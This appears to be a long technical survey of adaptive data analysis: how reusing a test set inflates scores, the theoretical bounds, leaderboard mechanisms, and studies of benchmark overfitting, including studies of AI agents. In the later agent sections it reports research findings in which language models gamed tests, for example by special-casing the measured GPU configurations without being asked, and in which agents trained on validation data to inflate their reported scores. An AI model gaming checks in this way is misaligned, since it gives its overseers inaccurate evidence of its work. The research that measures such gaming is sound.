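1. Draw random records from G and use them to measure how strongly the new query correlates with each query on the list. Combine these correlations into a predicted answer.
2. If the prediction is within about α/2 of the sample average, report the prediction.
3. Otherwise, report the sample average, rounded to a multiple of α/2, and add the query to the list with a sign that shows the direction of the error.

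Private multiplicative weights follows the same plan but stores a weight for every possible record, whereas Huh's mechanism stores only queries. Density guarantees that the list of queries never needs more than about 128/(λα²) entries. The rest of the proof is the counting argument for rounded averages. Given the random numbers, the correction rounds and their rounded answers and signs determine every query the analyst asks. The number of possible queries is therefore exponential in the length of the list, not in k. The sample size gets one factor of 1/α² from the length of the list and another from Hoeffding's inequality, giving 1/α⁴.

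This doesn't contradict the lower bound. If the attack's population were dense relative to a distribution the mechanism could sample from, the mechanism could collect the secret keys itself.

The number of records required grows quickly as α shrinks. An error of one percentage point on the scale from 0 to 1 corresponds to α = 0.02 here. For 10,000 queries and λ = 1/2, the constants in the proof then require about 3.3 trillion records, compared with 645 million for fresh blocks. Even without constants and logarithms, the rate improves on √k/α only when k exceeds about 1/α⁶. Huh leaves open whether 1/α⁴ can be reduced towards the 1/α² that fixed queries need.

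Simulations and designed experiments often meet the density condition. The condition also holds when a company labels a random part of a fixed pool of documents and only wants to know about that pool, because the company can draw unlabelled documents from it at will. Nobody has an exact sampler for photographs, medical records or text from the world at large. A large public data set can't replace one, because it assigns zero probability to records outside it.

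### Queries in batches

An attack that needs many rounds fails if the analyst can react to answers only a few times. If the queries come in r batches and each batch is answered from a fresh block of records, a sample of order r·log k/α² is enough. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, gives the equivalent error bound, √(r·log k/n). *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* gives a looser bound, r·√(log k)/√n, which corresponds to r²·log k/α² records, or ten times as many for ten batches. Both papers cite the same work by Dwork and colleagues.

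Dwork and colleagues also describe a mechanism that works even when the start of each batch is unknown. It splits the sample into r small blocks and one large held-out set. It answers each query from the current block and checks the answer against the held-out set with a noisy comparison. If the two disagree, it reports an answer from the held-out set and moves on to the next block. A block can give misleading answers only to queries that depend on its earlier answers, so each batch uses up at most one block, and none are used up if the analyst's reactions to earlier answers don't lead to inaccurate ones. However, the held-out set has to be 288 times as large as all the small blocks together.

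Batches have to be large to improve on the best general rate. For r rounds of about 1/α² queries each, Livni's lower bound of √r/α² equals √k/α, the rate that the mechanism of November 2026 achieves for queries asked one at a time. At an accuracy of one percentage point, batches of 10,000 queries therefore do not improve the rate. They still greatly reduce the actual number of samples needed, because the bound for answering each batch from a fresh block of records has small constants. If a competition released its scores once a week for a year, 52 blocks of 64,500 records, or about 3.4 million in total, would be enough for 10,000 submissions.

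An analyst has to know r to choose a method. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* describes AdaptFun, a tool that estimates r from an analysis's source code without running it. The tool builds a graph whose points are the program's variables. An arrow goes from one variable to another if the first can affect the second's value, either directly or by deciding which branch of the program runs. Each variable has a weight, which is an upper limit on how many times the program computes it. AdaptFun then computes an upper bound on the number of queries along any path that visits each variable no more times than its weight.

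This bound can exceed the actual number of rounds but never falls below it. In one test program, a loop alternates between two branches, and only one of them passes its result to the next query. AdaptFun cannot detect that the branches alternate, so it reports about 2k rounds when there are about k. It gave tight bounds for most of the 25 test programs, but three with complicated nested loops took too long to analyze and needed a cruder version of the tool.

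When there are many rounds, adding noise can reduce the error far more than splitting the data. In one of the paper's experiments, a logistic regression with 1,000 rounds had a typical error of 0.216 with plain averages, 0.209 with split data, and 0.014 with noise.

A common way to tune a model is to run a program that tries a fixed grid of settings and picks the best, which takes one or two rounds. A developer who looks at every score before making the next change uses as many rounds as queries. No tool can recover that person's reasoning from source code.

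### Correlated records

If records can depend on each other, even a single query fixed in advance may have no reliable answer. Suppose there are two possible populations. In both, every record in the sample is 1/2 half the time. The rest of the time, every record is 0 in the first population and 1 in the second. If every record in the sample is 1/2, a mechanism cannot determine whether the expected average is 1/4 or 3/4.

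To exclude such cases, Raef Bassily and Yoav Freund proposed in 2016 to allow only concentrated queries. A query is concentrated if its average on a fresh sample is almost always within a small distance ε of its expected value. When the records are independent, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees this for every query, with ε of order 1/√n up to a logarithmic factor. When they are correlated, the requirement restricts which queries the analyst may ask.

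Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) prove in *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* that even if the queries are as concentrated as they would be for independent records, a mechanism that adds noise to sample averages can answer only about n of them. With independent records, it can answer about n².

The attack uses a sample with many copies of each record. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the possible records are divided into 100 groups, and the sample consists of one random record from each group, each repeated 100 times. The mechanism therefore effectively has only 100 records, which is the square root of n. The analyst asks queries that are 0 outside a single group. The sample average of such a query always lies between 0 and 0.01, so the query is concentrated. But the value of one distinct record can move the average by 0.01, compared with 0.0001 in an independent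 sample. Using a scoring method similar to the fingerprinting attacks, the analyst identifies the repeated record in one group after another, then asks a query that is 1 on those records and 0 elsewhere.

Rapoport and colleagues also show that adding suitable noise allows nearly this many queries, so the bound for noise-adding mechanisms is tight up to logarithmic factors. Their impossibility proof covers only mechanisms of this kind.

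Real data often violate the independence assumption. A test set may contain several questions about the same passage, several photographs of the same street or several visits by the same patient. For such data, the number of independent groups is a safer value for n than the number of records.

### An analyst who does not know the population

The attacks rely on an analyst who knows the whole population, including all the secret keys. Elder (2017) objected in *Challenges in Bayesian Adaptive Data Analysis* that such an analyst has nothing to learn from the data, and Nissim and colleagues later raised the same objection.

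Elder proposes a Bayesian version of the game in which both sides know a prior, a probability distribution over possible populations. The population is drawn at random from the prior, and neither side sees it. The natural counterpart of the sample average is the posterior mean, the expected answer given the prior and the sample.

Adaptivity still causes errors in this game. Elder uses error-correcting codes to construct a problem in which every mechanism that answers with some function of the posterior mean fails after on the order of n⁴ log n queries. These mechanisms include adding noise, rounding, and the Bayesian counterpart of private multiplicative weights. They therefore need at least about k^(1/4) samples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 32 records for a million queries, compared with 1,000 under the √k bound. Elder takes this as a sign that data analysis in practice may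 be easier than the √k bound suggests. However, the result applies only to this family of mechanisms, and it neither provides a mechanism that achieves the lower rate nor rules out stronger attacks.

Nissim and colleagues found a stronger attack in 2023. Their balanced model divides the adversary into a sampler, which chooses the population and draws the mechanism's records, and an analyst, which asks the queries. The two cannot communicate. Both programs may be public, but the analyst cannot see the sampler's random choices, including any keys.

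In the original attack, the analyst encrypts queries with the secret keys and so has to know them. Public-key encryption removes this need, because anyone can encrypt a message with a public key while only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. The attack then works as follows:

1. The sampler creates one master public key and a separate secret key for each of 2000n numbers. Each record consists of a number, its secret key and the master public key.
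2. The analyst asks for the master public key one bit at a time. The key is the same in every record, so any accurate answer reveals the bit.
3. The analyst runs Steinke and Ullman's attack, using the master public key to encrypt each number's value so that only the secret key for that number can decrypt it.

Identity-based encryption lets one public key serve many recipients, which keeps the records short. Separate public keys for all 2000n numbers would make every record longer than n bits. Identity-based encryption schemes exist if, for example, factoring large numbers is hard. The attack defeats every efficient mechanism within order n² queries, up to logarithmic factors, so hiding the population from the analyst does not improve the exponent for efficient mechanisms.

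Nissim and colleagues also prove a converse, that any efficient attack of this kind provides a form of public-key cryptography. Suppose two people want to agree on a secret while an eavesdropper hears everything they say. One plays the sampler and answers queries with sample averages, and the other plays the analyst. They stop at the final query, and each works out that query's population average. The analyst knows it because they constructed the query, and the sampler can estimate it by drawing enough new records. This average is a shared secret because, if the eavesdropper could also work it out from the conversation, a mechanism could use the same method to answer the final query correctly, and the attack would fail.

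The converse, that an attack implies public-key cryptography, assumes two features that all known attacks share. The analyst knows the true answer to the final query, and no efficient mechanism can answer that query after reporting sample averages for the earlier ones. In the balanced model, attacks of this form therefore exist if and only if public-key cryptography does. One-way functions are enough for an attack when the analyst chooses the keys, but they are not known to provide public-key cryptography.

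Several questions remain open in the balanced model. An attack of a different form might need only one-way functions. If public-key cryptography did not exist, some efficient mechanism might answer far more than n² queries. No attack of the known form can work against a mechanism with unlimited computing power, because two people cannot agree on a secret in public if the eavesdropper has such power. In the original game, an attack using one-time pads defeats such mechanisms when records are long enough. It is unknown whether one could answer exponentially many queries in the balanced model, however long the records are.

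Real analysts rarely know the population, and no ordinary data set has an encryption scheme built into its records, so the n² limit is unlikely to arise in practice the way it does in the proofs. Plain averages are still vulnerable to the majority-vote attack, which works without knowledge of the population because a random labelling is right half the time whatever the correct labels are.

### Analysts who do not try to mislead

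The remaining assumption is that the analyst uses every answer as effectively as possible to cause an error. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) describes two kinds of analyst who do not. In its model, the analyst's state of knowledge is a list of numbers that changes after each answer, and the analyst chooses the next query based only on this state.

When two progressive analysts in different states receive the same answer, the distance between their states shrinks to at most λ times what it was, where λ < 1. Progressive analysts therefore gradually forget, and the effect of an old answer fades at least geometrically. Zrnic and Hardt also assume that states have limited precision, so differences below some size Δ disappear. As a result, only the last K answers influence the analyst, where K depends on λ and Δ but not on the total number of queries.

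The counting argument for rounded averages now needs to cover only the possible values of K answers, and the sample size is of order K·log k/α², up to logarithmic factors. For instance, if the state behaves like a running average in which old answers lose a share 1 − λ of their weight each round, and Δ is 0.001, the numbers for 10,000 queries with α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 are as follows:

| λ | Answers that still matter (K) | Records needed with rounded averages |
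|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11 | 490,000 |
| 0.9 | 67 | 2.6 million |
| 0.99 | 690 | 26 million |
| 0.999 | 6,900 | 264 million |
| No forgetting | 10,000 | 383 million |

Adding noise does not improve the theorem for progressive analysts. A small change in the sample can slightly alter the early answers, and over many rounds these changes can build up until the analyst asks a completely different query. The last K answers may then depend heavily on a single record, even though each is private on its own.

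A conservative analyst reacts less and less to new answers. An example is gradient descent with a shrinking step size, where each new gradient moves the model less than the one before. Once the steps are smaller than Δ, later answers have no effect. If the step size in round t is 1/t and Δ is 0.001, this happens after about 1,000 rounds. Because only the first K answers matter, privacy losses stop accumulating after round K, and noise does reduce the required sample size, which is of order √(K·log k)/α², again up to logarithmic factors. A similar bound holds for gradient descent with a constant step size if the loss function is smooth and curved enough that different starting points lead towards the same solution.

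These results depend on limited precision. Without it, progressive analysts can overfit as badly as unrestricted ones, because an arbitrarily small trace of an old answer can still determine the next query. The same is true of conservative analysts whose reactions merely shrink over time. Zrnic and Hardt show that defining forgetting as seeing only the last few queries and answers is not enough either. Such an analyst can overfit as badly as one who sees them all, by writing earlier answers into the description of each new query and reading them back later.

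Numerical optimization sometimes meets these conditions, and for gradient descent one can check them from the loss function and step sizes. People are harder to classify. A developer may forget last month's scores, but the current code still contains every change the developer kept because of them. An early answer can therefore affect later queries as much as a recent one, and neither definition fits this way of working.

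## What has been measured when test sets are reused

To measure how much reuse has inflated a score, one would need the classifier's accuracy on the population, which nobody knows. Researchers estimate it from a second set of examples that played no part in development, then compare the two scores. The difference is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because a score on a much-used test set can be too high for several reasons:

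- Adaptive reuse: the developer builds new models in response to earlier scores on the same examples.
- Selection: the developer scores many models and reports the best result. The best score is partly luck, even if the developer fixed the whole list of models in advance.
- Contamination: test examples or their answers get into the training data.

The lower bound applies only to adaptive reuse. Selection inflates scores by a limited amount, since the best of 1,000 random labellings usually scores below 52% on 10,000 examples. With contamination, a model that has memorized the answers can score 100% on its first submission. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also distinguishes contamination from adaptive reuse, and calls the effect of adaptive reuse "adaptive overfitting".

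### Results from 2019

Later work on test-set reuse still relies heavily on two studies from 2019. In the first, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections that researchers had used to compare classifiers for almost ten years. They took 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources, following the original procedures for choosing and labelling them. They then tested models from a decade of research on the new images.

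Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 images, sampling error is only about one point.

Such a drop does not prove that reuse inflated the old scores. Let S and P be the old test set and its population, and S′ and P′ the new ones. For a classifier with accuracy query q, the drop is

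q(S) − q(S′) = [q(S) − q(P)] + [q(P) − q(P′)] + [q(P′) − q(S′)]

The first bracket is the effect of adapting to the old test set, plus ordinary sampling error. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two populations. The third is the sampling error of the new test set. A single model's scores are not enough to separate the first bracket from the second.

Recht and colleagues therefore compared many models. Later models had gone through more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so if adaptation caused the drop, they should have lost the most. They lost the least. In percentage points, the new accuracies were close to these straight lines:

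- CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 · old − 72.7
- ImageNet: new = 1.11 · old − 20.2

A gain of one point on the old CIFAR-10 test set thus corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one. The accuracy of an early method based on random features fell from 85.6% on the old set to 73.1% on the new one, while the best network's accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%. The ranking of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the top model dropped to third and the fourth rose to first, but AlexNet was 64th on both lists.

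The more likely explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models recovered their original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. Some adaptation could still have occurred. It could have raised every model's score equally, which would not change the slope, or raised later models' scores slightly more, which their advantage on harder images could hide.

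The second study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019), avoided the problem of matching two populations by using 120 Kaggle competitions whose organizers had split the test data in two at the start. Participants saw their scores on the public part throughout the competition, and the private part was used for the final ranking. If the split is random, both parts come from the same population, so a systematic difference between a submission's two scores must come from adaptation or selection.

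In most competitions the two scores agreed closely. For classification, Roelofs and colleagues estimated that overfitting typically affected accuracy by less than one percentage point, if at all, although the evidence was less clear for the highest-scoring submissions. The competitions with large differences usually had small test sets or non-random splits.

Deliberately tuning to the public score can still lower a team's final rank. In a Higgs boson detection competition with nearly 2,000 participants, one team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth, and its public results had a sharp peak absent from its private results. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows the competitions with the largest average differences between public and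 private scores. These extreme cases confirm that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

### Similar models and many classes

The majority-vote attack combines random, independent labellings, but the predictions of real models are neither random nor independent. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) found that modern image classifiers make highly similar predictions, and showed both in theory and in experiments that this similarity allows a test set to be reused more times before models overfit to it.

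The difference between two models' scores depends only on the images that exactly one of them gets right. If both models have an accuracy of 75% and make independent errors, such images make up 2 · 0.75 · 0.25 = 37.5% of the test set. If the models give the same answer on 85% of the images, the share is at most 15%. The variance of the difference is proportional to this share, so a test set compares the similar models at least as precisely as a test set 2.5 times as large would compare the independent ones.

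Similar models can still differ enough in accuracy to allow progress. Mania and colleagues point out that two models that agree on 85% of images can differ by up to 15 points. For comparison, the best ImageNet models of 2019 beat AlexNet by about 17 points when any of a model's top five guesses could count as correct. Higher accuracy also helps, because a score near 95% has only about a fifth of the variance of a score near 50%.

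The number of classes matters too. With two classes, a random label is right half the time, whereas with 1,000 classes it is right once in 1,000 times. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, studied an analyst who knows nothing about the correct labels. They proved that k queries on n examples with m classes can inflate a score by at most the order of

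max( √(k/(mn)), k/n )

up to logarithmic factors, compared with √(k/n) for two classes. Ignoring constants, 100 queries on 50,000 examples could gain 4.5 percentage points with two classes but only 0.2 points with 1,000. For 10,000 queries the difference is smaller, 45 points against 20.

Simple attacks fall far short of this limit. Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 submissions, each of which assigns one of 1,000 labels at random to each of 50,000 examples. The attacker counts each submission with an above-average score as a vote for its labels and each one with a below-average score as a vote against them, then gives each example the label with the highest total. By the same calculation as for the majority vote, this raises the score from 0.1% to only about 0.3%. With two classes, the score would rise from 50% to 64%.

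A developer who already has a good classifier may be able to use it to narrow each label down to two or three plausible candidates, and Feldman and colleagues did this in their experiments to strengthen the attack. Having many classes therefore protects best against blind guessing, which developers don't rely on in practice. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later determined how much overfitting is possible for any number of classes.

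ARC Prize, a competition in abstract reasoning, is an extreme example. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) reports that the competition's organizers had returned about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged a risk of overfitting. The answer to each task is a grid of coloured cells, so a random answer is almost never right and the majority-vote attack could not start. But with only 100 tasks, a system that can solve half of such tasks has a score with a standard error of five percentage points, so the best of many equally good entries could score well above its true level by luck alone.

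### Picking the best of many

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how a few companies could privately test several variants of a model there and publish only the highest-scoring one. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues simulated user votes and calculated the expected best score for up to 50 private variants.

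When all the variants are equally good, the highest of ten scores is on average 1.5 standard errors above the true value, and the highest of 50 is 2.2 standard errors above it, so most of the gain comes from the first few variants. If the variants differ in quality, picking the highest scorer is a sensible way to develop a model, and part of its lead is real. Its score is still too high on average, but scoring the chosen variant again using only new votes would remove the bias.

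Private testing can also lead to adaptive reuse if a company uses the results to build its next variant. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) also quotes a finding by Singh and colleagues that closed models appeared in more comparisons and that the site removed fewer of them. Their developers therefore got more data about the questions and preferences of the site's users. Singh and colleagues argue that this leads to overfitting to the site itself. A model can become better at satisfying these users without becoming better in general, and new votes on the same site would not reveal this.

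In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come close to isolating the effect of selection. They tuned the prompts of eleven language models for mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. They used one pool of questions to find a shortlist of prompts and a separate pool to score the shortlist. Because the second pool did not influence which prompts were shortlisted, selection could inflate the scores on it, but adaptive reuse could not.

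The best prompt's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value that gives some weight to every prompt on the shortlist. Part of this gap may exist because the best prompt really is better than the others. A fairer comparison is with a method that picks the best prompt on one half of the questions, scores it on the other half, and averages the results over ten random splits.

| Subject and search method | Best score on all questions | Picked on one half, scored on the other | Difference |
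|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | 0.81 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | 0.76 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | 0.73 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | 0.93 |

(Percentage points above the reference, averaged over eleven models and four search budgets. DSPy is a tool that optimizes prompts automatically.)

Scoring the winning prompt on the same questions used to select it therefore adds about 0.8 points to its score. A small part of this difference may arise because selecting the best prompt is less reliable with half the questions than with all of them.

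Selecting by validation score also seems to substantially hurt the results of AI agents that search for solutions on their own. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) lets agents enter 75 past Kaggle competitions offline. An agent typically writes many candidate programs, scores them on validation data and submits one. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments by Edan Toledo and colleagues in which choosing the submission by test score instead of validation score raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. This is the most that a better final choice could have added. Nobody can choose by test score in a real competition, and doing so favours submissions that were lucky on the test set.

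Earlier researchers had blamed overfitting to the validation data, partly because agents sometimes got worse the longer they searched. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this explanation on 30 of the competitions. In one version, the agents chose their own validation data and reported their own scores. In the other, a separate program scored every candidate on the same hidden examples. The program used 10% of the labelled data to guide the search and another 10% only for the final choice.

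With self-reported scores, the agents beat about 57% of the human entries after 24 hours and 56% after 72 hours. With hidden, fixed examples, they beat 72% and 76% at the same points. It made only a marginal difference whether the final program was chosen using the examples that guided the search or unused ones. If the agents had adapted strongly to the search examples, choosing with those should have worked much worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came mostly from noise, since an agent that keeps changing its validation data will eventually favour a mediocre program that got a lucky split. They also found programming errors that produced perfect validation scores. They do not rule out that true overfitting will appear when agents have more computing power.

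### Agents that see only scores

The effect of adaptive reuse is easiest to isolate when an agent can request scores but cannot see the examples. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) ran such an experiment, in which agents based on Claude developed models for eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and predicting income from census data. On each task, an agent trained models and scored them on a fixed validation set of at least 5,000 examples, for up to several hundred rounds. The paper compares these scores with scores on a holdout set that the agents never had access to.

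The validation and holdout results stayed close together on all eight tasks. Bertran and colleagues suggest that successful strategies are simple enough to describe in a few words, which can hold little detail about individual validation examples. To test this, they had another agent summarize each strategy in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A new agent received only the summary and the training data. In 38 of 41 cases it matched the original result or fell short by no more than 5%. In one case, a recipe for training a language model with about 30 unusual settings still worked after compression to 16 tokens, but not to eight.

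They also repeated the experiment, this time telling the agent after each submission only whether it had beaten the best score so far. The final models were as good as before or slightly better on all eight tasks, so the agent had not needed the exact scores.

The counting argument used for rounded averages also gives a guarantee for this restricted feedback. With 50 submissions, there are only about 14 million ways to arrive at a seventh improvement. For 5,000 validation examples, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then limit the error of the seventh new best score to 4.7 percentage points with 95% confidence. A sharper inequality gave limits of 0.6 to 2.5 points on the five classification tasks, depending on the task and the number of improvements. The observed validation and holdout scores differed by 0 to 1.9 points.

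A second experiment found a small but measurable inflation of test scores. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, had a language model improve a program that predicts the type of forest from geographical data. The model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and the simplest rule was to accept whichever change most raised the score on a fixed test set. They measured the real improvement on a holdout set of 50,000 examples.

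Over 30 runs, the final score overstated the improvement by an average of 0.43 percentage points on 2,000 test examples and 0.15 points on 10,000. The real improvement was about seven points in both cases. For comparison, a majority-vote attack that learned only whether each of 200 random labellings scored above one half would raise its score on 2,000 examples by about ten points.

Individual decisions were less reliable than one would expect from the final score. With 2,000 test examples, the rule accepted about 390 changes over the 30 runs, and 75 of them brought no improvement on the holdout set. Sun and colleagues distinguish three possible causes of such errors: choosing the best of eight candidates, testing again in every round, and adapting later candidates to earlier decisions. The first two would cause errors even if each round had fresh data.

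One comparison suggests that adaptation played only a minor part. A stricter rule corrected for the total number of candidates but not for adaptation. With 10,000 test examples, it accepted about 195 changes, none of them false. But it was so strict that it could have hidden a small effect of adaptation. With 2,000 examples, it accepted only about one change per run and reached barely a third of the possible improvement.

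Gains from such a search can also carry over to new tasks. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, let an agent rewrite its own code for eight days. It proposed 99 new versions, and the system accepted seven because they did better on private data from a fixed set of tasks. The average grade on these tasks rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The final version beat the original on four benchmarks not used in the search, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the selection tasks.

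The later gains were less uniform. The version accepted at step 47 did better than the final version, from step 85, on two of the four outside benchmarks, although the final version scored higher in the search. This could be overfitting to the selection tasks, noise, or a real trade-off between different kinds of task.

### Agents that see the test examples

The results change when an agent can inspect the examples as well as the scores. In another experiment, Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the validation data and told them to maximize the validation score no matter what. For several tasks, they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels that rewarded memorization. At 38 of the 102 points where an agent reported a new best score, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score.

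The agents often inflated their results by training directly on the validation examples, which is contamination rather than adaptive reuse of scores. Fresh agents that received only a 128-token summary of the strategy could not reproduce any of the 38 inflated results. They also fell short in six of the 64 other cases, so failure to reproduce a result is a useful warning sign but not proof of misconduct.

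Contamination can be less obvious when a system improves its own tools. An agent's harness is the code around a language model that manages its prompts, memory and tools. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined methods that automatically revise a harness after studying the agent's attempts at a set of tasks. Earlier work had often reported final results on those same tasks. On all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, revising the harness raised the average success rate of three models from 67.6% to 69.7%.

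They then used 45 tasks to revise the harness, ten to choose a version and the remaining 34 to test it. The average success rate on these 34 was 63.2% before and after the revision. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence of severe overfitting to the tasks used in the search. But with 34 tasks and two runs of each, one changed outcome moves a model's result by about 1.5 points, so the test is too small to distinguish no improvement from an improvement of two points. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on an earlier version of the benchmark, where the gains from one optimization method, GEPA, transferred weakly or turned into losses when new tasks arrived.

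Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, found more direct evidence in the programs themselves. Three leading language models repeatedly rewrote programs for graphics processors to make them faster on a fixed set of configurations. Of the 53 programs that became at least 5% faster on these, 16 were wrong or less than 5% faster than the original on a configuration held back for the final test. Many of the 16 contained special treatment for the measured configurations, although nobody had asked the models to game the test. Two of the 16 fell short because the final configuration left no room for improvement. The final test was also deliberately different from the others, so the failure rate measures how well the programs handle new conditions rather than how much a score on one population was inflated.

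A language model may also have seen a public test set before development begins. Bertran and colleagues point out that their guarantee assumes the agent learns about the validation data only through the feedback they control, which would not hold if the agent had memorized some of that data. On tasks such as ImageNet, they prohibited pretrained models, whose training data might overlap with the validation set. The agent itself may still remember validation data, so they recommend repeating the experiment with data collected after the agent's training ended.

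## How much data a fair evaluation needs

Where researchers could measure it, reuse without contamination has usually inflated scores by about a point or less. An organizer who wants a guarantee before the evaluation starts has to allow for worse, and the number of records this takes depends on four decisions:

- Which scores have to be accurate. A developer may need every score to decide what to try next, whereas a prize committee only needs the best one.
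- How many evaluations there will be.
- Whether later submissions can depend on earlier scores and, if so, how often participants get to react.
- How small a difference matters. If every score is within one point of the truth, two models whose scores differ by one point could still be in the wrong order. Ranking them reliably requires scores within half a point, which takes four times as many records.

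### A budget for 10,000 model versions

Suppose a developer wants to score 10,000 versions of a model and accepts a 5% chance that any score is off by more than the allowed error.

| When the developer sees the scores | Records for an error of one point | Records for an error of half a point |
|---|---|---|
| All at once, for a fixed list | 64,500 | 258,000 |
| In ten batches, with a fresh sample for each | 645,000 | 2.6 million |
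| After every submission, with noise added | 67 million | 270 million |
| After every submission, with a fresh sample for each | 645 million | 2.6 billion |

Reacting to every score therefore takes about a thousand times as many records as using a fixed list, even with the better of the two methods. Reacting nine times takes only ten times as many as using a fixed list.

The figures for noise come from Rogers, Srebro and colleagues (2019), in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis*, who combined earlier proof techniques to get the smallest constants they could. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the error is at most, apart from a small correction,

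√(k/(2δ))/(nσ) + σ·√(2·ln(4k/δ))

The first term limits the gap between sample and population, which shrinks as the noise grows. The second limits the noise itself. (The theorem as printed has only half of the second term, but the paper's own tail bound for normal noise gives the whole of it, and the table uses that.) With the best choice of σ, the number of records is about

n = 4·√(k·ln(4k/δ)/δ) / α²

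In the example, σ is about a tenth of a percentage point, so participants would hardly notice the noise.

This bound gets worse quickly if the organizer wants more confidence, because δ appears under the square root. In *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019) derived a bound that depends on δ only through logarithms. For 10,000 queries and an error of one point, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.5% increases the number of records required from 67 million to about 235 million under the first bound, and from 96 million to about 118 million under the second.

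The bounds by Rogers and colleagues and by Jung and colleagues both improve greatly on the older transfer theorem, with which adding noise needed fewer records than fresh samples only for hundreds of thousands of queries. Noise now needs fewer records above about 190 queries with the Rogers bound and about 340 with the Jung bound. These crossover points hardly depend on the accuracy, since all these requirements grow as 1/α². The sample needed at the crossover is still large, at 8 to 16 million records for an error of one percentage point and 85,000 to 160,000 for an error of ten. A developer with fewer records or fewer queries than that does better with fresh samples.

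In the example, each batch needs 64,500 records, so using batches takes fewer records in total than adding noise as long as there are no more than about 1,000 batches.

A sharper proof would not greatly reduce the number of records needed when noise is added to the answers. Rogers and colleagues tested their upper bound on the root mean squared error with an attack that asks many random queries, then a final query that combines the answers. On 5,000 records, the bound was within a factor of 2.5 of the observed error, even after 50,000 queries. In that setting, a better analysis could reduce the number of records by a factor of about six at most.

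The table leaves out the November 2026 mechanism of Gribelyuk and colleagues, because their proof requires far more records than fresh samples do.

Developers who only want to know whether each version beats a fixed reference model can estimate the difference between the two directly, on the same examples. If no version disagrees with the reference on more than 5% of examples, which the developer can check without labels, the difference has a small variance. Bernstein's inequality, which refines Hoeffding's by taking the variance into account, then shows that about 14,000 records are enough for a fixed list of 10,000 versions and an error of one point. Blum and Hardt also recommend paired comparisons, because the best entries in a competition tend to fail on the same examples.

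The lower bound means that no efficient method can guarantee accurate scores to every possible participant beyond about n² adaptive evaluations on images or text. It does not show whether a particular benchmark is still reliable, before or after that point. Checking that requires scoring the models on new examples.

### Reporting only improvements

The lower bound assumes that every answer has to be accurate. A leaderboard displays only each participant's best result, so Blum and Hardt ask for less: the displayed number should always be close to the highest true accuracy among the participant's submissions so far. Their mechanism, the Ladder, does the following with each submission:

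1. Compute its score on the test set.
2. If the score beats the displayed one by more than a margin η, display the new score, rounded to a multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, leave the display unchanged.

The displayed score can rise at most about 1/η times, however many submissions there are. The participant's strategy and a list of which submissions raised the score, and to what value, together determine every submission. For k submissions, there are at most about (4k/η)^(1/η + 2) such lists. The logarithm of this number is of order log(k/η)/η, compared with order k when every submission gets a score. If η is of order α, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then give a sample size of order log k/α³.

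Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, simplified the Ladder mechanism to displaying the best score so far at a precision of η, and tightened the bound. For 10,000 submissions and a precision of one point, Zheng's theorem requires about 29 million records, less than half as many as adding noise does. The advantage grows with the number of submissions, and for a million the Ladder needs about 42 million records while adding noise needs about 760 million.

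These figures cover the case where a participant's score climbs through all 100 possible values. If only 20 of the 10,000 submissions raise the displayed score, the same kind of counting gives a figure of about four million. An organizer can count the improvements as they happen and state the error based on that count.

The guarantee assumes that each participant has only one account. A participant with M accounts gets M displays to learn from, and the number of records needed grows in proportion to M, so ten accounts raise it from 29 million to about 290 million. If a participant opens a new account for every submission, the Ladder reveals as much as an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt suggest running one copy of the mechanism for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each participant, so that the organizer doesn't need to know who is behind an account.

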